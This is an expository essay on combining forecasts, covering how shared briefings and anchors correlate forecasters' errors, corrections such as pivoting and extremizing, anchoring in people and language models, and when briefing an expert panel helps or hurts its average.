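### The trap in yes-or-no questions

Most of the measured correlation between forecasters' errors on yes-or-no questions can come from the unpredictability of the events, which links their errors even when they share no mistakes. Suppose the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and two forecasters each report the true probability plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 (ignoring the limits at 0 and 1). Their errors still correlate at about 0.88.

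Each error is the forecaster's noise plus the gap between the true probability and the outcome, which is the same for both forecasters. For an event with probability p, the gap has variance p(1 − p), which averages 1/6, or about 0.167, when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The noise has variance 0.15², or 0.0225, so the shared gap accounts for 0.167/0.189, or 0.88, of the total variance.

This figure correctly measures how little averaging can improve the Brier score. One forecaster scores 0.189 on average, and averaging an unlimited number of them would lower that only to 0.167, a 12% reduction. By the formula, ten such forecasters are worth 1.1 independent forecasters. But for estimating the true probabilities, the same ten are worth ten, because averaging reduces the variance of their noise from 0.0225 to 0.00225.

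A constant bias shared by all forecasters doesn't affect a correlation, so adding 10 percentage points to every forecast would leave it at 0.88 but worsen the Brier scores by 0.01. Shared noise raises the correlation only slightly. If a misleading briefing caused half of each forecaster's noise variance, the correlation would rise to 0.94, and if the briefing caused all of that variance, the correlation would rise to 1.

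The correlation also depends on the choice of questions. If every event had a true probability of either 5% or 95%, the same two forecasters' errors would correlate at 0.68. If one study finds a lower correlation than another, its questions may just have been more predictable.

### Other ways to measure dependence

Correlating the forecasts with each other, without using the outcomes, does not isolate shared error, because good forecasters also agree when they are both close to the truth. The forecasts of the two noisy forecasters above would correlate at 0.79, and those of two perfect forecasters would correlate at 1.

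Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collect correlations between experts from several fields, including 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They also ran an experiment in which 16 fantasy baseball players, split into four groups, valued unnamed professionals using supplied statistics that were the same for everyone in a group. Valuations correlated at 0.88 in the group whose statistics overlapped most with one another, and at 0.61 in the group whose statistics overlapped least. This suggests that a briefing full of redundant items makes its readers' judgments more alike. But the sample was small, and those two groups also differed in how many statistics they saw and in whether they were judging batters or pitchers.

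Researchers can try to remove the agreement that comes from being right by holding the outcome fixed statistically, as Broomell and Budescu do in their model. On yes-or-no questions, this removes only some of that agreement. With the outcome held fixed, the two noisy forecasters' forecasts would still correlate with each other at 0.71, because both know whether an event was likely. Jurors' votes likewise stay correlated because of the evidence they share.

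Another method is to count how often forecasters are wrong together. On multiple-choice questions, two forecasters who independently picked wrong answers at random would sometimes pick the same one, so a higher rate of matches suggests a shared source of error. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so we can only count how often both forecasters are wrong. That count can mislead. If true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, two perfect forecasters who each backed the likelier outcome would both be wrong on 25% of questions, whereas independence would predict about 6%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites reports that more capable language models have more strongly correlated errors, and the same caution applies to those reports.

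The most useful quantity for deciding whether to brief a group may be the average product of two members' errors, without first subtracting each member's average error. The Brier score of the group's average forecast would approach this value as the group grew, so it includes shared bias, shared noise and the unpredictability of the events. An organiser could calculate it for a briefed and an unbriefed group on the same questions. A lower value for the briefed group would mean that the briefing improves the average forecast even for a very large crowd.

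## Why an average gives shared information too much weight

A shared briefing can make a group's average forecast worse even if the briefing contains no mistakes and every forecaster uses it correctly. Each forecaster is right to give it a lot of weight, because it is a large part of what that forecaster knows. It is a much smaller part of what the whole group knows, but averaging the forecasts keeps the weight that was appropriate for one person.

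### One shared signal and ten private ones

Suppose ten analysts are estimating the carmaker's deliveries. All ten have read the same survey of dealers, and each has also made one private inquiry, such as a call to a supplier. They have no other information. The survey and each inquiry give an estimate equal to the true figure plus an error. The eleven errors are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. S is the survey's estimate, and T is the mean of the ten private estimates.

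An analyst with two equally reliable estimates should report the midpoint, which has an error variance of 1/2. The average of the ten reports is therefore half S and half T, and its error variance is

(1/2)² × 1 + (1/2)² × 1/10 = 0.275

Someone who could see all eleven estimates would weight them equally. S would get a weight of 1/11 instead of 1/2, and the combined estimate would have an error variance of 1/11, or about 0.091. Adding analysts would not solve the problem, because every report contains half of the survey's error. As the group grows, the error variance of the best combination approaches zero, but the average's never falls below 0.25.

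The ten analysts would do better as a group if none of them had seen the survey. Each would then report only a private estimate, with an error variance of 1, and their average would have an error variance of 0.1. The survey halves each analyst's error variance but nearly triples the group's. By the earlier break-even formula, it makes the average less accurate for any group of more than three. Da and Huang report a similar pattern in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*. On a website for company earnings forecasts, viewing more public information made individual forecasts better but the consensus worse.

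Giving some analysts more weight than others doesn't reduce the weight on the shared information, S. Every report gives S a weight of 1/2, so any average whose weights add up to 1 does too, and so does the median.

The average relies even more on the survey if only some analysts have other information. *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* (Peker, 2022) shows that if a fraction p of the group has private information and gives it weight w, the average is expected to keep a fraction 1 − pw of the shared signal's error. Here p is 1 and w is 1/2, so half of the error remains. If only two of the ten analysts had made an inquiry, p would be 0.2 and 90% of the error would remain.

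In *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987), Clemen examined how a decision-maker should learn from experts whose shared information makes their opinions dependent. According to Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), Granger showed in 1989 that a simple average is inefficient when each forecaster's information is half shared and half private. Kim, Lim and Shaw reached the same conclusion in a 2001 paper on analysts' earnings forecasts. *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Information-Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2004) addresses the bias that public information causes.

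### Recovering the private information

An organiser who knew S, and how much weight the analysts gave it, could subtract its contribution from the average. But a briefing is often a stack of articles rather than a number, and the organiser may not know what readers concluded from it. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, proposed also asking each forecaster to predict the average of everyone else's forecasts. This second prediction is a meta-prediction, and they call their method of using it pivoting.

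Each analyst knows that the other reports will be half S and half private estimates. The analyst can't see those private estimates but expects them to be close to the true figure, and the analyst's own report is the best available guess at that figure. The meta-prediction is therefore half S and half the analyst's own report. Since that report is itself half S, the meta-prediction is three-quarters S and one-quarter the analyst's private estimate. If A is the average report and M is the average meta-prediction, then

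A = S/2 + T/2

M = 3S/4 + T/4

Solving these equations gives

S = 2M − A

T = 3A − 2M

Suppose the survey indicates 444,000 deliveries (S) and the private estimates average 400,000 (T). The average report will be 422,000 and the average meta-prediction 433,000. The organiser can work out S and T from these two averages, then combine one part S with ten parts T to get 404,000.

This calculation depends on knowing that the analysts gave their two sources equal weight. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, gives the more general formula for a large crowd, which is

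best estimate = A + (A − M)/(pw)

Misjudging pw can cause a large error. If pw is really 0.5 but the organiser believes it is 0.1, the formula gives 312,000. Palley and Soll therefore proposed a cautious version, the minimal pivot, which treats pw as 1 and so moves the average by A − M, from 422,000 to 411,000. Rilling's neutral pivot moves it twice as far, to 400,000. Rilling proves that, in a large crowd that fits the model, moving the average by up to twice A − M never does worse in expectation than the simple average, whatever p and w are, but a larger move can.

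| Method | Weight on S | Error variance, 10 analysts | Error variance, unlimited analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1/2 | 0.275 | 0.250 |
| Minimal pivot | 1/4 | 0.119 | 0.063 |
| Neutral pivot | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Best combination | 1/11 with 10 analysts | 0.091 | 0 |

In this example, the neutral pivot removes the survey altogether, so it does exactly as well as averaging ten analysts who never saw it.

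There are theoretical reasons to also ask forecasters what they expect the average forecast to be. *Robust forecast aggregation* shows that if many experts have signals that are independent given the outcome, and the organiser doesn't know how those signals arise, no rule based on their forecasts alone offers a better guarantee than always answering 50%. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2023) shows that an infinite population's beliefs, together with some members' expectations of the average belief, are enough to identify the truth. This result allows for correlated information.

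### How well pivoting works

Palley and Soll tested pivoting by asking people to predict how many times a biased coin would land heads in 100 flips. Everyone saw the same sample of flips from the coin, and some or all participants also saw an extra sample. Their main experiment used 72 coins. Rilling later compared several methods on data from these experiments and others, with the following typical errors (root mean squared):

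| Task | Simple average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has a private sample | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins, some people have a private sample | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Coins, some people see one extra sample in common | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Prices of pictured groceries | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |

The neutral pivot had a smaller error than the simple average in all twelve datasets, which also covered trivia and basketball games. The difference was statistically significant in ten of them, though only at the lenient threshold of p < 0.1. Pivoting helped least with the coins for which the better-informed participants all saw the same extra sample. The model assumes private errors are independent and so average out, but an error in that extra sample would have affected all of those participants.

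For calories and groceries, even the neutral pivot adjusted the average too little. In hindsight, the best multiples of A − M would have been 5.7 and 7.8, respectively. This may be because people expect others to think as they do, which brings M too close to A. If every analyst expected the others to agree with them exactly, A and M would be equal and pivoting would change nothing.

The same happens when nobody has any private information, so pivoting could not have corrected the typist's error in the carmaker's packet. A similar problem may limit pivoting for calorie estimates, where even the best multiple would have reduced the typical error only to 353. Perhaps most people misjudge calories in the same direction and few know better.

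Poor meta-predictions can also make the estimate worse. If the analysts overestimated one another's reports by 5,000 on average, the neutral pivot would be 10,000 too low.

Mistakes that differ from person to person matter less in a large group. Suppose each meta-prediction in the worked example had an additional independent error with a variance of 1/2. With ten analysts, the neutral pivot's error variance would rise from 0.1 to 0.3, above the simple average's 0.275. The minimal pivot's would rise only to 0.169. With 100 analysts, the neutral pivot's error variance would be 0.03, against about 0.25 for the simple average. Rilling likewise found that the neutral pivot performed poorly in groups of about five.

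Palley and Soll also found that many participants shared an error, with forecasts and meta-predictions both drifting towards 50 heads, perhaps because some people assumed that coins are usually fair. If both answers drift by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't reveal the error. The minimal pivot therefore helped more with coins that were close to fair than with heavily biased ones.

### Other ways to bring out private information

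Peker's surprising overshoot method instead counts how many meta-predictions are above the average report. In a very large group of analysts, the private errors cancel, so the average report is half S and half the true figure. Each meta-prediction is half S and half that analyst's own report. An analyst's meta-prediction is therefore above the average report exactly when the analyst's own report is above the truth. If 30% of the meta-predictions are above the average report, 30% of the reports are too high, and the method picks the report with 30% of the reports above it. Because it always chooses an actual report, poor meta-predictions can't push the estimate outside the range of the reports. In Rilling's comparison, it had the smallest error in four of the twelve datasets, including the coins with one extra sample in common.

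For questions with a fixed set of answers, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that more people give than the group predicted. Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes, but the members expect, on average, that 75% will. "No" is then surprisingly popular, at 35% instead of the expected 25%, and it is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know about Harrisburg also know that many others will get the question wrong, whereas people who believe the capital is Philadelphia have little reason to expect disagreement.

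This method can avoid the limit that misleading evidence places on a majority vote, but only if some jurors know that the evidence is misleading and realise that the others don't. Those jurors expect to be outvoted, so their answer can be surprisingly popular even if they are a minority.

Peker proposes another approach, which is to reward forecasters for the accuracy of the group's average instead of their own. In the worked example, each analyst should then give the survey a weight of 1/11 and their private estimate a weight of 10/11. This would raise each report's error variance from 0.5 to about 0.83, but it would improve the average to the best possible combination of the survey and the private estimates, with an error variance of 0.091.

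Peker tested whether people would do this in an experiment with 321 students. Each student saw ten coin flips that everyone saw and ten that nobody else saw, so the best individual forecast was the midpoint between the two samples, as it is for the analysts. Some students were paid for their own accuracy. The others were paid for the accuracy of a group of 5, 10 or 30, in which every other member was a computer program that repeated the shared sample. The students paid for group accuracy moved their forecasts further towards their private sample than those paid individually, by an average of 4.5 heads per 100 flips in groups of 5, 6.5 in groups of 10 and 3.8 in groups of 30. Most of those who adjusted in this direction still didn't go far enough.

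In a second experiment, the other nine members of each group had seen only the shared sample, and the average shift was 3.4. A contest among ten fully informed people, with a prize for the most accurate, produced no such shift. Ties are rare in a group that small, which weakens the incentive contests should give people to stand out and avoid sharing the prize. The groups that were paid for joint accuracy each had only one informed member, so it remains unclear how well several informed people would coordinate their adjustments.

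### Probabilities and extremizing

When forecasts are probabilities, a common correction is extremizing, or moving the averaged probability away from 50%. The right amount depends on how much of the forecasters' information is shared. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket holding one fair coin and one coin with two heads. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it land heads. Both should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. If they saw the same flip, the right combined probability is also 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it is 4/5. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine how much extremizing is needed.

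Forecasters' information can partly overlap if each sees two flips instead of one. If all the flips land heads, each distinct flip doubles the odds that the coin has two heads.

| Flips seen by both forecasters | Distinct flips | Average forecast | Right combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% | 94% |
| 1 | 3 | 80% | 89% |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 80% |

A briefing works like increasing the number of flips that both forecasters see, so a group that shares one generally needs less extremizing. If an organiser works out the right amount from forecasters with varied sources, then applies it to a group that has read the same packet, the resulting probabilities will probably be too extreme. Satopää and colleagues' full model calculates the best amount of extremizing from how much each forecaster knows and how much of that knowledge overlaps.

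Extremizing away from 50% can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose a briefing correctly states that 10% of similar companies file for a stock listing by March. Two forecasters each have private evidence that raises their probability to 30%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, together they justify a probability of about 62%. But extremizing would lower the 30% average because it is below 50%. Peker and Wilkening (2025), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, warn that extremizing can do harm when forecasters share a biased starting probability. Their method first estimates that starting probability from the forecasters' meta-predictions.

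### Too much shared information, or too little confidence?

In Satopää's example, two experts know the outcome's long-run average and share one other piece of information, and each also has a private piece. Averaging their forecasts gives the shared piece exactly the right weight and the private pieces too little, so the result is underconfident, meaning that it stays too close to the long-run average. Satopää therefore considers it not entirely accurate to say that averaging fails because it counts shared information too many times.

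Suppose two analysts would each expect the carmaker to deliver 400,000 cars if they had no news. The packet shows that domestic deliveries are 20,000 higher than expected. One analyst also knows that European deliveries are 10,000 higher than expected, and the other knows the same about Asian deliveries. Each reports 430,000, so the average is 430,000, but their combined information points to 440,000. The average is too low because it includes all of the packet's news but only half of each analyst's private news.

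The two diagnoses differ because they assume different kinds of information. In the worked example with the dealer survey, every source measures the same total. Each new inquiry makes the survey less important, so its weight should fall from 1/2 to 1/11. In Satopää's example, the pieces of information are additive, so learning about Europe doesn't make the domestic news less important. Real briefings probably contain both kinds of information.

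Under both diagnoses, private information gets too little weight, but their corrections can move the average in opposite directions. Suppose European and Asian deliveries are each 10,000 lower than expected instead of higher. Both analysts then report 410,000, and the best estimate is 400,000. Extremizing would make the average worse by moving it further from the starting expectation of 400,000. But each analyst would expect the other to report 420,000, so the minimal pivot gives 2 × 410,000 − 420,000 = 400,000. Meta-predictions help here because they show that the private news contradicts the packet. Someone who has only the forecasts can't detect this contradiction, and does best over many questions by moving the average away from the starting expectation.

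Satopää also proves that medians and trimmed averages share the simple average's weakness. If forecasters have finite amounts of information, any method whose answer always falls strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts, when those forecasts differ, must lose or distort some of that information. The loss is small when forecasters share nearly everything they know, as with the ox at Plymouth. Forecasters of world politics tend to know different things, and in the Good Judgment Project, which collected thousands of probability forecasts of political and economic events, moving the average away from 50% made it considerably more accurate.

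*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses data from geopolitical forecasting tournaments to examine why methods of combining forecasts work. Its model separates bias, noise (variation unrelated to the outcome) and information (variation that tracks the outcome). Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of the forecasters' information. An organiser who only averages a briefed group's forecasts can therefore expect to smooth out differences in how people read the briefing, but needs another method to make full use of what they know beyond the briefing.

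## Anchoring on a number that everyone was shown

Anchoring occurs when an earlier number shifts a later estimate more than it should as evidence. If a briefing contains such a number, it shifts every reader's estimate in the same direction, so averaging the estimates doesn't remove the shift. The dealer survey showed that an average can overweight a shared number even when each forecaster uses it correctly. Anchoring also makes each forecaster's own estimate worse than it needs to be.

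### Telling anchoring from sensible use of a number

It is often right to move an estimate towards a number in the packet. Suppose an analyst's own research points to 400,000 deliveries, and the packet quotes a three-month-old consensus forecast of 460,000. The consensus is still evidence because the forecasters knew the industry, but some of their information is out of date. If the right weight for it is now a quarter, the analyst should answer 415,000. An analyst who gives it half the weight will answer 430,000, and the extra 15,000 is anchoring. The right weight depends on the number, and might be more than half for a past growth rate but is zero for a random number.

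Researchers rarely know how much weight a number deserves, so the classic experiments use a number that participants can see is random, and so deserves none. Some participants get a high number and others a low one. If the two groups' estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the number must have caused the difference. A third group sees no number, and its estimates serve as a baseline for checking whether high and low anchors shift estimates by the same amount.

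In the best-known example, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Psychologists summarise such results with an anchoring index, the gap between the two groups' estimates divided by the gap between the anchors. Here it is 20/55, or 0.36, on a scale where 0 means the anchor had no effect and 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

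Expertise gives only limited protection against anchoring. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents tour a real house and read an information packet in which the asking price varied between agents. Kahneman later put the agents' anchoring index at 41%, against 48% for business students with no experience of property. But an asking price is normally evidence of a house's value, so some of the agents' anchoring may have been sensible.

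A large replication has the same problem. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated an anchoring experiment in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants and found larger effects than the original study. However, their participants read true statements, such as that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York or, for other participants, less than 6,000 miles. The results are strong evidence that a number in the question moves people's answers, but weaker evidence that a random number does.

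### Professional forecasters and last month's figure

Many briefings contain the latest value of whatever the group is forecasting. Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, tested whether professional forecasters stay too close to that value. They used the average forecasts from a survey covering ten monthly US statistics from the early 1990s to 2006.

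Last month's figure is evidence, so a forecast near it isn't necessarily a mistake. But if forecasters gave it the right weight, it wouldn't predict their errors. Campbell and Sharpe therefore checked whether outcomes tended to be higher than forecasts that were above the recent figures, and lower than forecasts that were below them. This pattern was statistically significant for eight of the ten statistics. For some of these, the average of the last three months predicted the errors better than last month's figure alone.

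In this model, the forecast is a weighted average of an unbiased expectation and the recent figure. For consumer confidence, the recent figure received about 40% of the weight, so if the index was 100 last month and an unbiased forecast would be 110, the survey average would be about 106. For retail sales, the weight was about 20%, and the gap between the forecast and the recent figure explained a quarter of the variance in forecast errors.

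Averaging many professionals' forecasts had not removed these errors, but a bias that recurs every month can be corrected afterwards. Campbell and Sharpe's estimate implies that the consumer confidence forecast should be moved away from last month's figure by a further 71% of the gap between the two, which takes 106 back to about 110. Bond traders seem to have made a similar adjustment, since bond yields responded only to the part of each surprise that traders couldn't have predicted from the old figure.

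The interpretation of this pattern as anchoring is less certain than the pattern itself. Campbell and Sharpe acknowledge that forecasters may have other reasons to stay near a common starting point, such as protecting their reputations, even if they privately expect something else. Other economists have objected that the apparent bias in the test comes from the forecasters' extra information. Birz, Dutta and Yu (2015), in *Exceeding Expectations*, again found that past announcements predict the errors in survey forecasts of economic statistics.

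### One anchor or many

Suppose the analysts' estimates would average 400,000, the correct value, if they used only their own research. Now suppose each analyst gives a weight of 0.3 to an irrelevant number and 0.7 to their own research.

| Numbers in the packets | Group's average estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 400,000 |
| 500,000 for everyone | 430,000 |
| 500,000 for half, 320,000 for half | 403,000 |
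| 500,000 for half, 700,000 for half | 460,000 |

The group's estimate moves 30% of the way towards the average of the anchors. The errors from different anchors therefore cancel only if some anchors are too high and others too low. An organiser who doesn't know the answer can't choose anchors that balance around it, and numbers from the same optimistic source won't balance by chance.

Adding forecasters reduces the error from anchoring if the anchors' errors are independent and average zero. Suppose each of 25 analysts sees a different old forecast, typically wrong by 100,000, and that this error typically shifts the analyst's estimate by 30,000. The average of the 25 estimates typically shifts by only about 6,000, because the typical shift in the average falls with the square root of the number of analysts. If all 25 see the same old forecast, the average typically shifts by the full 30,000.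 Sharing the anchor doesn't make any single analyst less accurate, so a test of individual accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference.

Few experiments seem to have directly compared one shared anchor with several different ones. The closest evidence comes from a social influence experiment in which everyone in a group saw the same misleading average.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Another person's estimate can act as an anchor, but it is usually also evidence, because that person may know something. It also counts as influence in the earlier sense, since one member's answer affects another's.

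In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the police recorded in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times, earning money for accurate answers. For two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw every member's answers.

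Both kinds of feedback made the estimates much more alike but hardly changed the error of the group's combined estimate. Students still became more confident. The true value was also nearer the edge of the range of estimates. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by counting how many of the 12 estimates were below the truth and how many were above it, then taking the smaller number, which can be at most six. It was about one lower with feedback than without.

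The average that students saw was often a poor guide. A few enormous guesses raised the mean first estimate for murders to 838, when the true figure was 198. Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's accuracy by the geometric mean, which extreme guesses affect much less. For murders, it was 174. Typical guesses were slightly too low on all six questions, so an inflated average pulled them in the right direction. Lorenz and colleagues think this explains why the group's error fell slightly when students saw the average. If typical guesses had been too high, the same feedback would probably have made the group less accurate.

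Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that individual students had become more accurate. The original team accepted this in *Reply to Farrell* (Rauhut, 2011) and explained it with the ambiguity decomposition: if disagreement falls and the group's squared error stays the same, the average member's squared error must fall by the same amount. So the experiment gives little reason to think that influence makes the average estimate worse, but it does give a reason not to treat close agreement as a sign of accuracy.

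Discussion may help people more than seeing each other's numbers alone. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) gave groups of eight to ten students 90 seconds to discuss each question in an online chat that also displayed their first estimates. Afterwards, the students' estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of 16 questions. Students who answered twice by themselves didn't improve on any. These results are for individuals, whose errors tend to fall when a group converges, so they don't show how much the group's average improved. The students could also exchange reasons, and a good reason can correct an error shared by everyone's first estimates.

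Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested how seeing other people's estimates affects the accuracy of a group's average. They placed people in networks of 40. Each person gave an estimate, saw information about their neighbours' estimates and could then revise their own. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in others one central person was connected to everyone else. A control group revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's. The average became more accurate in the networks with equal connections, because people with more accurate first estimates tended to revise them less.

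Suppose the truth is 400 and two forecasters say 410 and 450, so their average is 430. If the first moves 20% of the way to that average and the second moves 60%, their new estimates are 414 and 438, which average 426. If both had moved by the same fraction, the average would have stayed at 430. The gain depends on the more accurate forecasters moving less than the others, and it doesn't always appear. In a follow-up experiment on financial forecasting, individuals became more accurate but the group's average did not measurably improve.

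In the networks with one central person, the outcome depended on how accurate that person was. A single estimate that everyone sees works like a number in a briefing, and the group's average moves towards it whether it is right or wrong.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to find out why such results conflict. Groups did better with evenly spread influence when first estimates were roughly symmetrical, and with uneven influence when a few guesses were far too high. A few huge guesses badly distort a simple average, and a randomly chosen influential member is unlikely to have made one of them. These results may not carry over to probabilities, because the reanalysis covered only estimates of positive quantities. Extreme guesses are also less of a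 problem for panels that forecast events, since probabilities can't be higher than 100%.

### Anchoring in language models

Irrelevant numbers in a prompt can also move a language model's answers, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) tested six open models and reports mostly positive but very uneven effects. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that in simulated price negotiations, a seller's anchoring influenced models much as it influences people, but had less effect on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that reasoning reduced anchoring more than any other remedy, but no remedy eliminated it.

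*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) separates anchoring from trust in a source. Each of 50 factual questions came with 1.5 times the true answer, the true answer divided by 1.5, or no number. Some prompts attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and others attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source".

When the anchors were random numbers, the small open model Qwen3-8B had an anchoring index of about 0.95 on a logarithmic scale. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, and the model's answers were typically about 2.15 times as large with the high anchor as with the low one. The larger gpt-oss-120b had an index of about 0.04, so its answers differed by only about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices.

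The low figures may understate anchoring in forecasting. A model that can recall the answer can ignore any anchor, but no model can recall next quarter's deliveries. In preliminary tests, GPT-6.1 Sol recalled so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for anchoring. Jhang also cites Lou and Sun (2026), in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when prompted to ignore the number.

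Asking a model for several estimates doesn't reliably reduce anchoring. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates in one reply, Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.34 but gpt-oss-120b's rose to 0.20. Running more copies of one model doesn't solve the problem either. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traces the effect to connections between a model's internal components, and every copy has the same connections. Combining different models should reduce the effect if some of them are less susceptible to it. Taking the geometric mean of one answer from Qwen3-8B and one from gpt-oss-120b would give an index of about 0.49.

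### A market price or crowd forecast in the prompt

A market price or a crowd's forecast is usually good evidence, so a model that ignored it would often do worse. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of how well models use such a number. The test used 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament with 925 human forecasters. In the first study, the median forecast of twelve models had a Brier score of 0.20, close to the human median's 0.19.

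In the second study, GPT-4 and Claude 2, both now long outdated, each made a forecast, then saw the median human forecast and could revise. The prompt warned them against giving the crowd too little or too much weight.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of first forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Brier score after seeing the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Brier score of a simple average of model and human forecasts | 0.13 | 0.14 |

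Both models improved, but a plain average of the model and human forecasts was significantly more accurate than the models' revised forecasts. The models may have moved less than halfway towards the crowd. If so, they could have anchored on their own first forecasts.

The further a model's first forecast was from the human median, the more the forecast moved, with correlations of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. Sensible updating would produce this pattern, but so would an indiscriminate pull towards any number in the prompt. The experiment can't distinguish between the two because every run used the real human median. Researchers would need to use false medians, too high in some runs and too low in others, and check whether the models discounted them when they conflicted with the other evidence.

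More recent results also favour keeping the two forecasts separate. Alur and colleagues' system was less accurate than the prices on a set of actively traded markets, but combining its forecasts with those prices gave better results than the prices alone, so the forecasts must have contained some information that the prices lacked. Most ForecastBench systems did poorly against the price they were shown, but this is weaker evidence, since a weak system might do even worse without seeing the price.

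An organiser who has the market price can add it after the models have answered, but can't easily remove its influence from answers that already reflect it. Suppose five copies of a model would each forecast 80% without the price, and the market price is 60%. If the organiser trusts the two sources equally, the combined forecast should be 70%. But if the copies are given the price and each moves 90% of the way towards it, they will all forecast 62%. If the organiser treats that 62% as independent of the price and gives the two equal weight, the result will be 61%, which gives the models' own evidence a weight of only 5%.

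Hiding the price also has a drawback. If a model forecasts 80% and the market price is 10%, the gap is a good reason to check whether the model missed something. Schoenegger and colleagues' procedure allows for this check by showing each model the crowd's forecast only after it has made its own. The organiser can then use the revised forecast if the model has found new evidence, and otherwise average the first forecast with the crowd's.

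## Common briefings in panels of human experts

Organisers of expert panels commonly send every member the same background document before asking for a judgement. The document adds to what each member knows, but it also gives all of them the same omissions and mistakes. Whether it improves or worsens the panel's average depends on the number of members and the errors they would have made without it.

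### The case for briefing everyone

A briefing supplies facts that some members lack. Suppose the carmaker closed a factory for a month, which reduced its deliveries by 50,000, and only three of the ten analysts know about it. The other seven estimates will be about 50,000 too high, so the average will be about 35,000 too high. One line about the closure in the packet would remove this error, which averaging can't do.

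A briefing also helps members answer the same question. Some analysts may count a car as delivered when it reaches a dealer, and others when a customer takes it home. Anyone who assumes the wrong definition will give the wrong number even if they forecast perfectly. A sentence in the briefing can settle the definition without making any claim about the future that could mislead members.

The best argument for a briefing is that it can correct a mistake the panel members already share. If all ten analysts wrongly believe that a subsidy for electric cars has expired, a briefing with the correct date reduces their common error. A briefing that only corrects shared mistakes improves the average forecast of a panel of any size.

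### A worked example of the trade-off

Accuracy and independence conflict when a briefing reduces members' individual errors but adds to the error they have in common. Suppose that without a briefing each member's errors have a variance of 4, and any two members' errors correlate at 0.1. The briefing halves the variance to 2 but raises the correlation to 0.6. The variance formula for an average then gives these results:

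| Members | Error variance of the average, unbriefed | Error variance of the average, briefed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 1.21 |
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The briefing makes the panel's average forecast more accurate when there are up to three members, but less accurate when there are four or more. With ten members, it raises the typical error of that average from about 0.87 to 1.13, even though it lowers each member's typical error from 2 to 1.41. An organiser who checked only each member's accuracy would conclude that the briefing had helped.

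Whether a shared briefing helps a panel depends on each member's variance as well as the correlation. The briefing raises the common variance (the correlation times the variance) from 0.4 to 1.2 and lowers the individual variance from 3.6 to 0.8. The break-even panel size is the fall divided by the rise, 2.8/0.8, or 3.5 members. If a better briefing cut each member's variance to 0.6, with the correlation still at 0.6, the common variance would be 0.36, which is less than without a briefing, so panels of every size would benefit.

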